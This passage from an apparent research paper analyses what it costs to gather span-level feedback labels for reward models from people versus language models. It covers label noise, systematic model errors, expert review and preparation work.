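A 660-fold difference in price can pay for many wrong labels if the mistakes are random. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 and has the right sign with probability $q$. The average label then points in the right direction with strength $2q - 1$ and has variance $4q(1-q)$. To separate good phrases from bad ones equally reliably, the number of labels must grow in proportion to

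$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

This is 0.14 when $q$ is 0.9 and 6 when $q$ is 0.6. If people were right 90% of the time and the model 60%, replacing one human label would take about 43 machine labels. That would raise the machine budget from $25 to about $1,070, still a small fraction of $16,500. At 50% accuracy, no number of labels is enough, and below that, more labels make training worse.

The formula does not apply to mistakes that a model makes every time. If a model always marks an acceptable phrase as an error, it will repeat that mistake however many labels it produces. Finding such mistakes requires comparing the model's marks with human judgment, which adds more to the budget than the labels do. Checking 500 examples at $1.65 each costs $825, or 33 times the original bill.

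Having experts review every automatic mark removes nearly all the savings. In Riley and colleagues' study, experts took only 2% to 12% less time to review automatic marks than to mark translations from scratch. At the same time saving, reviewing all 10,000 examples would cost between $14,500 and $16,200. Starting from the automatic marks did improve the quality of the experts' marks.

The budget also leaves out the work done before paid annotation begins. CH-Wang and colleagues first ran a pilot study in which three annotators explained what they liked and disliked in 100 answers. The researchers used these explanations to list 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. Wu and colleagues had to write detailed instructions and select and monitor their workers. Machine labeling also needs preparation. Kasner and colleagues marked 84 texts themselves to choose a prompt, and found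 that removing the detailed guidelines lowered Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11. The amount of preparation hardly depends on the number of examples, so small datasets require the most preparation per example.

Developers may also have to pay for new annotations when they switch to a new policy, at $16,500 from people or $25 from a model. Wu and colleagues did not use their reward models to grade ChatGPT's answers, because models trained on T5's mistakes might not detect another system's.
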